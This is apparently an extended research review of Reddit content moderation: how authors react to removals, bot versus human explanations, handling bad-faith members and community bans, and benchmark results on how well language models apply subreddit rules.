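The survey of 907 people suggests how authors feel when a post is removed. In the 849 written answers, 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% were frustrated (an answer could fall into more than one category). When asked directly, 60% disagreed that the removal was fair. One autistic respondent, who had posted in a disability forum, described how much effort it takes her to write something that others will receive well, and her sadness that nobody would now read it. Respondents who had spent longer on a post were less likely to think its removal was fair.

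About 40% of respondents reported receiving an explanation. They rated the removal as fairer than the other respondents did and were slightly more willing to post again. An explanation seemed fairer when it told people something they hadn't known. Whether it arrived as a comment, a private message or a label on the post made no detectable difference.

People who found the rules clear thought the removal of their post was fairer, but people who had read the rules before posting thought it was less fair. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite about reading the rules, but its regression results show this.) This makes sense if careful readers believed they had complied. Some respondents complained that moderators had removed their post even though they followed every rule. A message that only points to the rules is almost insulting to these people. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2023),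 in *Common sense or censorship*, similarly found that sending users to the community guidelines for more information lowered their trust and made the outcome seem less fair. Their experiment included 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal.

Only 8.2% of the people contacted for the survey took part, and 81% of respondents were men. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of how many authors whose posts were removed feel wronged. The survey also covered posts rather than comments, in communities of all kinds.

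#### What other members learn

In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, onlookers became more active after public explanations of removals, but moderators removed their posts as often as those of similar users. The researchers could not see who had read an explanation, which would make any effect harder to detect.

Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Balancing Acts*, which analyses about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After moderators removed their posts, users broke fewer rules and earned more upvotes. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, a news article from the University of Florida, where Qiu teaches, that these users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed, and that the effects were stronger when moderators gave reasons.

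The two findings about onlookers may be compatible. Someone who sees a moderator remove a post for lacking a source might start adding sources but still break other rules, so total removals would barely change. The 40 subreddits may also have rules that are easier to learn by watching. But the rise in upvotes deserves caution, because upvotes also rose after a removal on ChangeMyView, and the more careful comparison did not show that the removal caused the rise.

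Removal explanations remain far from universal, even where people argue most. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* dropped r/politics, which had 8.4 million members, from its planned sample because it found no removal explanations there.

### Whether it matters that a machine does it

Most of the evidence suggests that people respond to moderation by a machine at least as well as to moderation by a person. In the 32 million posts, human explanations were no better than those from bots at preventing later removals. In the survey, the source made no detectable difference to how fair a removal seemed. Moderators often paste in a standard text, so human and automated explanations may look much alike. Contrary to their hypothesis, Gonçalves and colleagues found that participants rated algorithmic moderation as more transparent than human moderation, especially when nobody gave a reason. The source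 also seems to matter little when people report someone else's content. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), participants saw the process as about equally consistent whether a bot or a person would review their report.

In the largest comparison, *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025. They sorted the explanations by whether they came from a bot, a moderator's personal account, or an account shared by the moderation team. Bots posted 86% of the explanations.

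The researchers then estimated how likely each author was to withdraw, meaning to cut back on posting far more than people ordinarily do from month to month. Authors who neither withdrew nor kept having posts removed counted as compliant. Average compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a team account. Withdrawal was lowest after messages from bots and highest after those from team accounts. Repeated rule-breaking barely differed, because most people did not have another post removed, whoever had contacted them.

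Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule and a person as passing judgement. A team account may feel like an office nobody can argue with. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask anyone how they felt.

Bots and people also send different messages. More than half of the bots' explanations concerned the author's account, for example that it was too new or had too few upvotes, compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts. Being told to wait a week is annoying, but it isn't a criticism, and the author doesn't have to do anything else. This difference can't fully explain the bots' advantage, which appeared for every type of violation and was largest for harmful or illegal content. But moderators probably handle the subtler cases of each type, and they work in different communities. Bots explained removals of harmful content in 302 subreddits, and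 moderators did so from personal accounts in 1,032. A person may also have made the decision behind a bot's notice.

The data don't show that handing removals to a bot would improve behaviour, but they do give some reason to doubt that members will rebel just because a bot tells them about a removal. Most of these bots probably checked simple things like an account's age or a missing question mark, which leave little to dispute. If a language model is used to judge whether a remark about an opponent's motives is hostile, the author can reasonably contest the result, and people may accept such judgements less readily from a machine.

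### What faster removal and AI-written reasons could add

A language model could review a comment in seconds. On a forum where moderators often take more than two hours, this could stop a quarrel before anyone replies, and the Facebook results suggest that other members would then behave better. But ChangeMyView removes a hostile comment even when the rest of it is sound, so instant removal would also take away good arguments before anyone had read them. Wrongful removals would happen just as quickly, so it matters a great deal how often moderators reverse automated decisions. An immediate notice may not be best for the author either. Srinivasan and colleagues ask whether delaying it might persuade more people to come back, but nobody has tested this on ChangeMyView.

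The greater gain may come from explanations. Writing a specific reason for every removal is a lot to ask of volunteers, and Jhaver, in an article from Georgia Tech, questions whether it is fair to expect it. A language model could draft each one. The critic of the street closure could learn that the point about the hospital bus is welcome, that calling the poster an idiot breaks Rule 2, and that the comment can go back up without that sentence. This would give the author new information, which was linked to a sense of fairness in the survey, and would keep the argument in the discussion.

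But longer and friendlier messages are not always better. Zhou and colleagues found that among people who had posted harmful content, longer explanations and warm, direct address were both associated with more repeat violations. Step-by-step reasoning was associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which an author can easily fix. These are correlations, and repeat violations were rare, so the wording of messages would need to be tested before relying on these findings.

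A fluent explanation can also be wrong. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) warns that a model's reasoning might convince a moderator that a harmless comment is hateful. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they are also more persuasive, and a busy moderator may not check for them. If the stated reason is not what produced the verdict, an author who appeals is arguing against the wrong thing, and giving that reason would be a poor way to meet a legal duty to explain the decision. Explanations can still help moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), professional moderators worked faster when they saw a structured explanation of how a post broke the policy, while generic explanations made no difference.

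There is little evidence about how authors respond to AI-written reasons. *Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) found that personalised interventions reduced toxic behaviour more than standard ones did, but the users in the experiment were language models. People whose comments have just been removed during an argument may react differently.

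A forum could test this without leaving any abuse up. Moderators would make every removal themselves, and each author would be randomly assigned the standard notice, an AI-written one, or an AI-written one that a moderator had checked. The forum could count later violations, successful appeals and departures. It should also ask authors whether they understood why their comment was removed, since someone who stops posting after a removal may have learned the rule or may have given up.

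## Keeping out people who argue in bad faith

Warnings and explanations do little to stop a member who understands a rule and breaks it anyway. Moderators then have to decide whether that person may stay, and they can't judge that from one rude comment. They also make some of these decisions in advance by limiting who may speak in a community, on what subjects and to what standard.

### Boundaries and what they cost newcomers

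Many subreddits let people post only after their account has reached a certain age or collected some upvotes. This slows down spammers and people who return under a new name. Anyone has usually been able to read the posts, although *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit is restricting access for people who don't log in.

r/AskHistorians, where the public puts questions to people who know the history, has unusually strict boundaries. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, observed it for almost a year and interviewed 18 people, many of them moderators. Questions must concern events at least 20 years old. Anyone may answer, but answers have to be original, detailed and comprehensive, and writers must give sources if asked. Moderators delete jokes, anecdotes and guesses. (They now have to keep out AI-written text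 too, as Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes.)

In April 2017, a question about photographs of a wartime sex show reached Reddit's front page and drew 723 comments, of which moderators removed all but 39. Most of the removed comments contained no history. When the thread had 594 comments, a moderator counted 534 that asked where the comments had gone or complained about the removals. Reddit's comment count includes removed comments, so visitors arrived expecting a lively discussion, found a column of removal notices, and asked about them, which gave the moderators more comments to remove. A summary of the rules at the top of the thread may have prevented some of these comments, as it did on r/science, but it didn't prevent most of them.

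Readers benefit from the strictness, since upvotes can favor a weaker answer. One expert told Gilbert that a mediocre answer, posted early by someone who had once read a chapter on the subject, got 30 or 40 upvotes, while his own later answer got 8 or 10. In a census of subscribers, 91.6% of respondents thought the moderators' efforts were about right, though this overstates approval because people driven away by the rules were unlikely to respond. Even with these rules, the forum grew from about 594,000 subscribers in April 2017 to more than a million by September 2019.

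A forum for public argument can't simply copy these standards, because they suit questions experts can answer. In a thread about a bus lane, a rule requiring published sources would keep out a resident who watches cyclists squeeze past parked vans every morning.

### When outsiders arrive in numbers

Most visitors to that thread were probably just curious. Reddit users call it brigading when people from one community deliberately go to another to downvote, argue with or abuse its members. Reddit closed a racist subreddit for brigading and vote manipulation in 2013. Van der Stad (2022) reports in *The New Double Standard* that moderators have also had to deal with outsiders who brigade a community to get it banned. If Reddit judges a community by what appears in it, outsiders can presumably get it banned by posting the offending material themselves.

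A brigade looks much like a crowd from the front page at first, since both consist of unfamiliar accounts that mostly comment once. Warnings have little effect on either group because few of these people will come back. Moderators therefore rely on measures that treat all newcomers the same, such as requiring a minimum account age, setting AutoModerator to hold suspicious comments for review, or locking a thread. But an age limit also blocks comments from someone who joins that day to describe being evicted, and it doesn't stop outsiders from voting.

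### Breaking a norm and repairing it

Deliberative theory sets out how people should reason together about public questions. According to *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2023), it expects good discussion to be civil, rational, constructive, equal, interactive and aimed at the common good. Real discussions regularly fall short of this, even when they turn out well.

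*Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 subreddits. The moderators broadly shared the ideals of civility and rationality, but they put excluding people who act in bad faith ahead of equality, the idea that everyone should have the same chance to take part. By bad faith they meant repeatedly breaking norms and refusing to put it right. *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024), a doctoral thesis that developed the idea, found that moderators cared less about a violation than about the intention behind it, and used warnings partly to find out what the intention was.

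On this account, good discussion depends on members mostly following the norms (norm adherence) and on people dealing with breaches when they happen (norm repair). The word "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk. If someone says "Meet me at the bank" and a friend asks "Which bank?", the question starts a repair and the answer completes it, without anyone thinking the conversation has failed.

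An invented exchange shows how this could work on a forum:

1. In a thread about housing asylum seekers in a disused hotel, Martin writes that Leila's cost figures are a year out of date, and that she would know this if the hotel's owner weren't paying her to lie.
2. A member reports the comment. A moderator removes it, quotes the rule against accusing others of lying, and tells Martin he is welcome to repost the point about the figures.
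3. Martin either reposts the point without the accusation, or pastes the accusation under three more of Leila's comments.
4. If he reposts the point, the repair is complete and the thread gains a useful correction. If he repeats the accusation, the moderator warns him again and then bans him for a week. A permanent ban follows only if he returns and carries on.

Martin's first comment is the same in both versions, so the moderator learns whether he is acting in bad faith from what he does after the correction. Under ChangeMyView's limit of three removals in six months, moderators don't have to guess at anyone's motives, and old offences lapse.

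The model is based on what moderators report doing, and interviews can't show that repair improves discussions. Removal with a warning does seem to reduce rule-breaking, as the ChangeMyView and Facebook studies found, but the evidence on bans is less encouraging. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia in which people were more likely to break the rules after a temporary ban, although the researchers did not claim that the ban was the cause. How people behaved afterwards depended partly on how fair they thought the ban was and how involved they had been before it.

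Refusal is also harder to recognise than the example suggests. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs without finishing them. A member who seems to ignore a warning may not have noticed that their post was removed, as was the case for many people in the survey by Jhaver and colleagues.

The sequence also does little for Leila, whom Martin has accused in front of strangers of taking bribes. Restorative justice starts from what the injured person needs and asks the offender to help put things right. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025) explores software for this purpose, including ApoloBot, which helps moderators arrange apologies. Some targets would welcome an apology, while others would rather never hear from the person again, so a forum would need to ask them first.

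### Protection, or a name for dissent

Moderators can defend giving up some equality by arguing that a forum open to everyone isn't equally open in practice. A woman who moderates r/AskHistorians told Gilbert that she lets people assume she is a man, because the abuse is bad enough without becoming sexual. Another moderator received 200 messages in 40 minutes from someone he had banned, describing how the sender would dismember and eat him. Few people would keep volunteering or commenting under such treatment. In the six-subreddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, members who stayed silent were more likely to find the discussion toxic.

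This is good evidence that hostility and silence occur together, but weaker evidence that bans bring quiet people back. After about five years of strict moderation, 81% of respondents to the r/AskHistorians census were men. One African reader said they could probably answer some questions but didn't, because the questions were "worded negatively" and dispelling the stereotypes took too much energy. Most people who ask such questions probably mean no harm, so excluding people who argue in bad faith would not have helped that reader.

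The objection to exclusion is that moderators decide both what the norms are and who has refused to follow them, so norm repair maintains whatever norms a community has, including vile ones. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the rules of r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit for ridiculing overweight people, prohibited "fat sympathy". Someone who kept defending fat people there after a warning would have fitted the moderators' definition of bad faith.

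A fair rule can also penalize dissenters. Suppose Martin had answered the warning by linking to a register that listed Leila as the hotel owner's paid adviser. He would be contesting the decision with information useful to other members, but a tired moderator might see only a man repeating an accusation after being told to stop. Counting offences doesn't remove the problem, because moderators mostly review what members report. Imagine two people who each write one rude comment a month. One has unpopular views, and members report all of that person's rude comments but only a third of the other's. Over six months, moderators remove six of the dissenter's comments and two of the other person's, so only the dissenter reaches ChangeMyView's threshold for a ban.

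Sincerity is hardest to judge when the argument itself breaks the rules. r/AskHistorians bans Holocaust denial, and its moderators have learned to recognise a tactic they call "just asking questions", in which a denier poses as a curious student to spread doubt. They remove questions they think are tactical and reply to the others with a prepared text that answers common denialist claims. If they guess wrong, a real student can be left without an answer. Gilbert adds that publicly explaining such a removal may draw attention to the ideology, so these removals are a reasonable exception to the general case for giving reasons.

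Evidence on who gets excluded is patchy. The interviews on norm repair were with moderators, not the people they had banned, and Gilbert notes that her interviewees generally liked the forum. In the r/AskHistorians thread, though, most people whose comments were removed were confused about where the other comments had gone, and only a minority complained of censorship. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that more than two-thirds of Reddit accounts that post extremely toxic content do so only occasionally and otherwise mostly argue in good faith. A forum that banned people at the first offence would lose many of these users.

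Overall, this evidence favours excluding people for what they do after a clear warning, which others can check, rather than for motives a moderator has inferred. It also favours letting members dispute a warning without counting that as a further offence.

### Shutting out whole communities

Reddit sometimes closes entire communities. In June 2015, it shut five subreddits for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, and that August it shut r/CoonTown, a racist forum. Fortune (2015) reported that some users accused the site of acting arbitrarily, and one posted a list of other abusive communities that remained open.

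Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied what the members of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown did next. The researchers used software to find words unusually common in each forum, then checked by hand which ones people mostly used as hate speech. This left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Members were more likely to stop using their accounts than similar users elsewhere on Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not change significantly in the subreddits they moved to.

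Some people who seemed to leave may have opened new accounts, and a fixed word list misses insults invented later. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Can hate speech be banned online?*: the analysis includes comments in the banned forums themselves. Suppose someone used eight slurs a month in r/fatpeoplehate and two elsewhere. Closing the forum would cut that person's total by 80% even if their behavior elsewhere didn't change.

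Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this by counting only comments outside the banned forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits under a new rule against hateful content but did not suspend their users. They identified 112 of the larger forums and about 189,000 people who had commented in them. After the ban, these people used about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. Their slur use also fell relative to other users in the same threads, so the drop was not just because they moved to gentler topics. The most active members of the banned forums stayed on Reddit and commented 10% more in other forums.

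The two figures measure different things. Reddit, as a company, might reasonably care about the total amount of hate speech on its site. A moderator whose subreddit is about to receive the displaced users needs the 20% figure, which is a better guide to how they behave outside their old forum.

Some communities move to another site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, to their own websites. Activity fell after the moves, but the r/The_Donald community showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) notes that two standalone incel forums grew rapidly after Reddit's ban. Both findings can be true, since a new site may grow quickly and still be smaller than the subreddit it replaced.

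Other groups went to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that bans reduced the size and activity of the communities it studied, but that conspiracy believers were much more likely than other migrants to leave Reddit altogether. Those who left were more active and more toxic on Voat than migrants from the non-conspiracy community, and they kept talking to the same people as before. The destination may matter too. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that Voat was tiny when the exiles from r/fatpeoplehate arrived in 2015. By 2018, when Reddit banned communities devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, Voat already had many more users, several QAnon groups, and ordinary forums about games and technology.

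Closing a hateful forum therefore seems to improve the site that closes it, but it risks leaving a smaller and angrier group somewhere else. The findings are of little use for judging bans on people who only hold an unpopular position, for example on immigration, because most of the communities studied were organised around hatred or conspiracy theories. If a forum meant for debate banned people for their positions, it would also lose one side of the debate.

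### What an AI would need to know

An AI moderator that reads one comment at a time can't recognise bad faith in the moderators' sense, however good the model is, because the evidence isn't in the comment. It would have to treat both versions of Martin alike. It could also miss a brigade of fifty strangers who each post an acceptable comment within the same hour. A system that watches all the accounts together could spot the brigade sooner than a volunteer who checks the queue after work.

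Foote and colleagues had an AI attempt the repair. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited people who had had a toxic comment removed from one of seven subreddits to talk privately with a chatbot, and 893 agreed to take part. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot or to no chatbot. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and were given the removed comment but not the argument around it. Participants often complained that the bot lacked the context to see why their comment wasn't really toxic. One explained that they had been reacting to what a man had said to them and posted on his profile, then conceded that they shouldn't have written the comment.

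The first chatbots asked people why they had written their comments, and many found this condescending. A second set asked broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Signs of reflection rose from 12% of conversations to 34%, and hostility fell from 29% to 11%. But about 9% of people agreed to talk to the second set, compared with 20% for the first, so the later participants may have been easier to talk to.

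Over the four weeks after the removal, people who had been assigned a chatbot were no less toxic than those who hadn't, and moderators removed their comments about as often. People who had reflective conversations did not improve more than the rest. Current models converse far better, so a new trial might go differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a gracious reply as proof of good faith. Foote and colleagues suggest that people who talk to a bot in good faith might get a ban reversed. If forums adopt this, members will quickly learn what to say, so their next twenty comments would be a better test of good faith than the conversation.

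The researchers also propose giving chatbots more context, such as a person's recent comments and the communities they belong to. This would address the complaints, but years of someone's arguments about abortion, religion and disability benefits amount to a detailed political and medical profile, and a leak could harm them if anyone connected it to their name. A record can also bias the next decision. A model given a record of two earlier removals may classify an ambiguous joke as hostile, and removing the joke then makes the record look worse.

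Membership of a disreputable community is a particularly poor guide to who argues in bad faith. Only about 7% of the people Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified had commented exclusively in the banned forums, and on average the group used fewer slurs elsewhere after those forums closed. A system that excluded people for having belonged to those forums would have shut out many who were improving.

A narrower record would be enough for judging repair. It could contain the removed comment, the warning, the member's reply and the result of any appeal, and be deleted after a fixed period such as ChangeMyView's six months. The member should be able to see it, because a wrongful removal would count against them if nobody corrected it. A language model could compile the record, and a moderator could decide whether it shows bad faith. But the record would only cover people who keep the same account.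 When Gilbert described Reddit in 2020, opening a new account took only a username and a password, so a determined troll could start again without a record, while a regular member who had lost their temper twice would still have both warnings on file.

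## Whether AI can judge by a community's own rules

A ChangeMyView moderator knows the text of Rule 2 and remembers many earlier arguments about what counts as hostile. A language model's training gives it only a general standard of acceptable behaviour until someone supplies the community's own. Moderators or developers can write the community's standards into the prompt, show the model past decisions, or train it on many of them.

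### Prompts, examples and training

Writing the policy into the prompt is the quickest method. The prompt usually contains the community's name and description as well as the rules and the comment, and the verdict often includes the number of the broken rule. Reddit's Rules Hub works this way. Horne notes that it is optional, and according to Social Media Today, moderators can preview its effect before they switch it on and check logs afterwards. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that Reddit is offering it to all newly created communities. The method suits them because they have rules but no past decisions.

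Written rules leave out a lot, though. A model can't tell from "No low-effort posts" whether a one-line joke is welcome. Another weakness, according to Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, is that models prioritize their developer's instructions over those of whoever deploys them. On r/RoastMe, where members invite strangers to mock their looks, a developer's instruction to discourage cruel jokes could override the community's instruction to allow them. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules to suit the model, and volunteers to lose expertise if they stop judging comments themselves. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment.

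The second method also puts past decisions in the prompt, such as five earlier comments and what moderators did about each. Software can pick these by converting every comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then choosing the past comments closest to the new one. This fails when a forum has few decisions on record or has decided similar cases inconsistently. It can also fail when a past comment resembles the new one but differs in the detail that determined the moderators' decision.

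Developers train a model on thousands of comments that moderators kept or removed, adjusting it until its predictions match the moderators' decisions. The model can then estimate the probability that a new comment would be removed. It doesn't need written rules, but it learns the moderators' mistakes along with their standards, and it usually can't name the rule a comment broke. If the community changes a rule, someone has to retrain the model.

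### Applying written rules

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the first method. They searched old Reddit discussions for replies in which a moderator told someone which rule they had broken, and found 13,371 usable violations in 1,989 subreddits. They paired each one with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. The models received one comment at a time, with the full list of rules, and had to pick the broken rule or answer that none was broken.

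GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 57.7% right at best. Smaller open models from the Qwen3-VL family, released in 2025, scored between 37% and 52%. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%, so the researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 does only slightly better than a trivial strategy. That is a little harsh, because the trivial strategy never catches a violation, while GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43% of them, usually from a list of several, and correctly cleared 72% of the acceptable comments.

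Some of GPT-5.2's errors would also do limited harm. In an r/santamonica argument about a hotel, a commenter told an opponent "You must work for Dell" and then called Dell, a businessman, a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 instead chose the rule about respecting other members because of the insult to Dell, who was not a member. The comment would be removed under either rule, but its author would get the wrong explanation.

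The acceptable comments that GPT-5.2 flagged are a bigger problem. ChangeMyView's moderators removed about one comment in 180. At that rate, 18,000 comments would include 100 violations. If GPT-5.2 performed as it did in this test, it would label 43 of them correctly and wrongly flag about 5,000 acceptable comments. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because Kachwala and colleagues deliberately chose acceptable comments that were unpopular and close to a violation in the discussion. But even if the model wrongly flagged only 2% of acceptable comments, that would be 358 comments, more than three for every real violation.

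GPT-5.2 did best on rules that most communities share. It scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but 47% on rules requiring evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. Adding the discussion, the original post and its images improved the overall result by less than three percentage points. For contentious deliberation this is the wrong way round, since a forum that wants good arguments needs its evidence rule applied at least as reliably as its civility rule. (The scores may be somewhat too low. The violations date from before March 2023 and the rules from November 2025, so some rules had probably changed, and moderators may simply have missed some of the "acceptable" comments.)

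If a community has enough past moderation decisions, they help AI apply its rules. Mazzoni and Failla put the same questions to Jev v1.13 and Laya v0.3 in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026). These systems read ordinary-language instructions but return a choice and a confidence value instead of written text. In the six subreddits with the most data, which included ChangeMyView and r/IsraelPalestine, Jev scored 52.7% from the written rules alone and 65.1% when it also received the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit. The share of violations for which it named the right rule rose from 37% to 62%, and it cleared about as many acceptable comments as before.

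On the full test, where many communities had few or no past decisions, Jev improved only from 48.4% to 53.6%. Laya improved slightly on the full test but got slightly worse in the six large subreddits, so the method doesn't work equally well with every system.

Jev's confidence value was at least 80% for 45% of its decisions in the six subreddits, and about 80% of those decisions were right. A forum could leave the other 55% to people. About one in five of the confident decisions would still be wrong, which is too many for automatic removal in a political argument but may be acceptable for sorting a queue.

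### Rules nobody wrote down

Training can teach a model standards that the rules don't mention. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits in 2016 and 2017, along with other comments for comparison. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most of the removed comments and most of the comments it flags were removed.

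BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 when the researchers trained it separately for each community and 0.73 when they trained it once on pooled comments from 60 subreddits. ChatGPT, in a version the researchers do not specify, scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the rules. The rules helped on some subreddits, such as r/fantasyfootball, where they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT scored 0.82 there.

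To examine what a trained model had learned, Kim and colleagues also used a version that splits each comment into two parts at random, scores each part and adds the scores. Training on fragments lets the model score how strongly a single phrase predicts removal. "Russian" scored 0.96 on r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56 elsewhere, because members used it to accuse one another of spying for Russia. "Trump" scored 1.00 on r/Games, a video game forum, but 0.58 on r/politics.

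Such a table could show moderators habits they hadn't noticed, but it would work poorly as a set of rules, because a Russian who joins r/politics to discuss Russian politics would use the same word as someone making an accusation. The model's F1 score fell to 0.69 when it was given only three words at a time. Much of the difference between removed and acceptable comments therefore lies in longer passages.

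Moderators also want to encourage good comments. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise what a community values, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. They counted a comment as valued if its votes put it in the top 5% for its subreddit, and compared valued comments with those from the bottom 70%. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

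| Model | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | Prompt with community and parent comment | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Prompt with community and parent comment | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Prompt with community and parent comment | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | Training, with community and parent comment | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B (March 2025) | Training, with community and parent comment | 0.71 |
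| BERT (2018) | Training on each community | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT (December 2024) | Training on all communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT (December 2024) | Training on each community | 0.74 |

ModernBERT did almost as well when trained on all 15 communities together as when trained on each one separately, so most of its advantage came from learning what Reddit users upvote in general rather than what each community values. With plain prompts, models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. GPT-4o tended to reject short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. On r/AskHistorians, it sometimes overrated answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

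The test is somewhat unfair to the prompted models. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half the comments in the test were, so a model that took the question literally would say no far too often. The prompted models also gave yes-or-no answers, while ModernBERT gave graded scores, which usually raise AUROC. Gemma also learned to give one of two answers, so comparing its 0.71 with GPT-4o's 0.62 is fairer, and that gap is smaller than the one in the headline figures.

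Upvotes are also a doubtful measure of value. The historian who told Gilbert that a mediocre early answer had collected more upvotes than his own would presumably not want a model trained on upvotes. In a political forum, members may upvote a weak comment because they agree with it. Still, Goyal and colleagues showed that politeness is a poor substitute. Ranking comments from least to most toxic scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

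### When moderators disagree

Tests of AI on removal decisions treat a moderator's decision as correct, but another moderator might have decided differently. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. Most of these communities, such as r/moderatepolitics and r/socialism, discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The researchers counted a comment as disputed when two or more moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

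At most about one comment in thirteen was disputed. Alipour and colleagues report about one case in seven, but that figure is the share of moderators' actions that were disputed (13.5% of 4.3 million). Each dispute involves at least two actions, and the actions concerned 3.7 million comments in total.

The figures on bots are harder to interpret. Cases involving a bot account for 46% of the disputed actions, yet 87% of the dispute sequences start with a bot and end with a human. If both figures described the same cases, disputes among humans would have to average an implausibly high 27 actions or more. The figures probably cover different selections of cases, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. Still, when a bot and a person disagreed, the person nearly always took the final action.

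When a bot started a dispute, its first action was a removal 95% of the time. The data end with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and these bots were not language models. Many of their removals came from keyword filters. One filter removed a comment by someone who jokingly called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Another enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and removed a comment containing "entrenched".

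The 95% figure covers only contested removals, so it doesn't show that bots were usually wrong. At most 7% of the bots' roughly 1.9 million actions could have started a dispute. Moderators may also have set up some filters to hold comments for human review, in which case approving a comment later was part of the intended process.

Undisputed removals can also be wrong. In political subreddits, filters for words like "idiot" caught comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed these removals.

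Where moderators had recorded a reason, disputes often concerned the user's intent. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but about 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, harassment and hate speech were also more common in disputes, while formatting rules caused few disputes. Human moderators who reversed another human's decision had been moderators for an average of 51 days longer than the person they reversed. This small difference gives only weak support to the researchers' view that experts correct novices.

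#### How models did on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, but not the surrounding discussion. It had to approve or remove the comment, and the last recorded decision counted as correct.

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Suppose 50 of 100 comments should be removed, and a model removes 20, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its removals that are correct, is 15/20, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the 50 that it removes, is 15/50, or 0.30. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30), which is 0.43. The same calculation for approvals gives 0.69, so the macro-F1 is 0.56. On these comments, flipping a coin would score about 0.50 and approving everything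 0.33.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Dispute involving a bot | Dispute among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Flash (version not stated) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

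The models did poorly even when no human had disagreed, and when humans had disagreed, the best model did about as well as chance. Scores can fall below 0.50 because macro-F1 is low for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across eleven versions, the standard deviation was 0.07 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is large given that all the scores in the table fall between 0.39 and 0.61. For the larger Qwen3 32B, it was 0.03.

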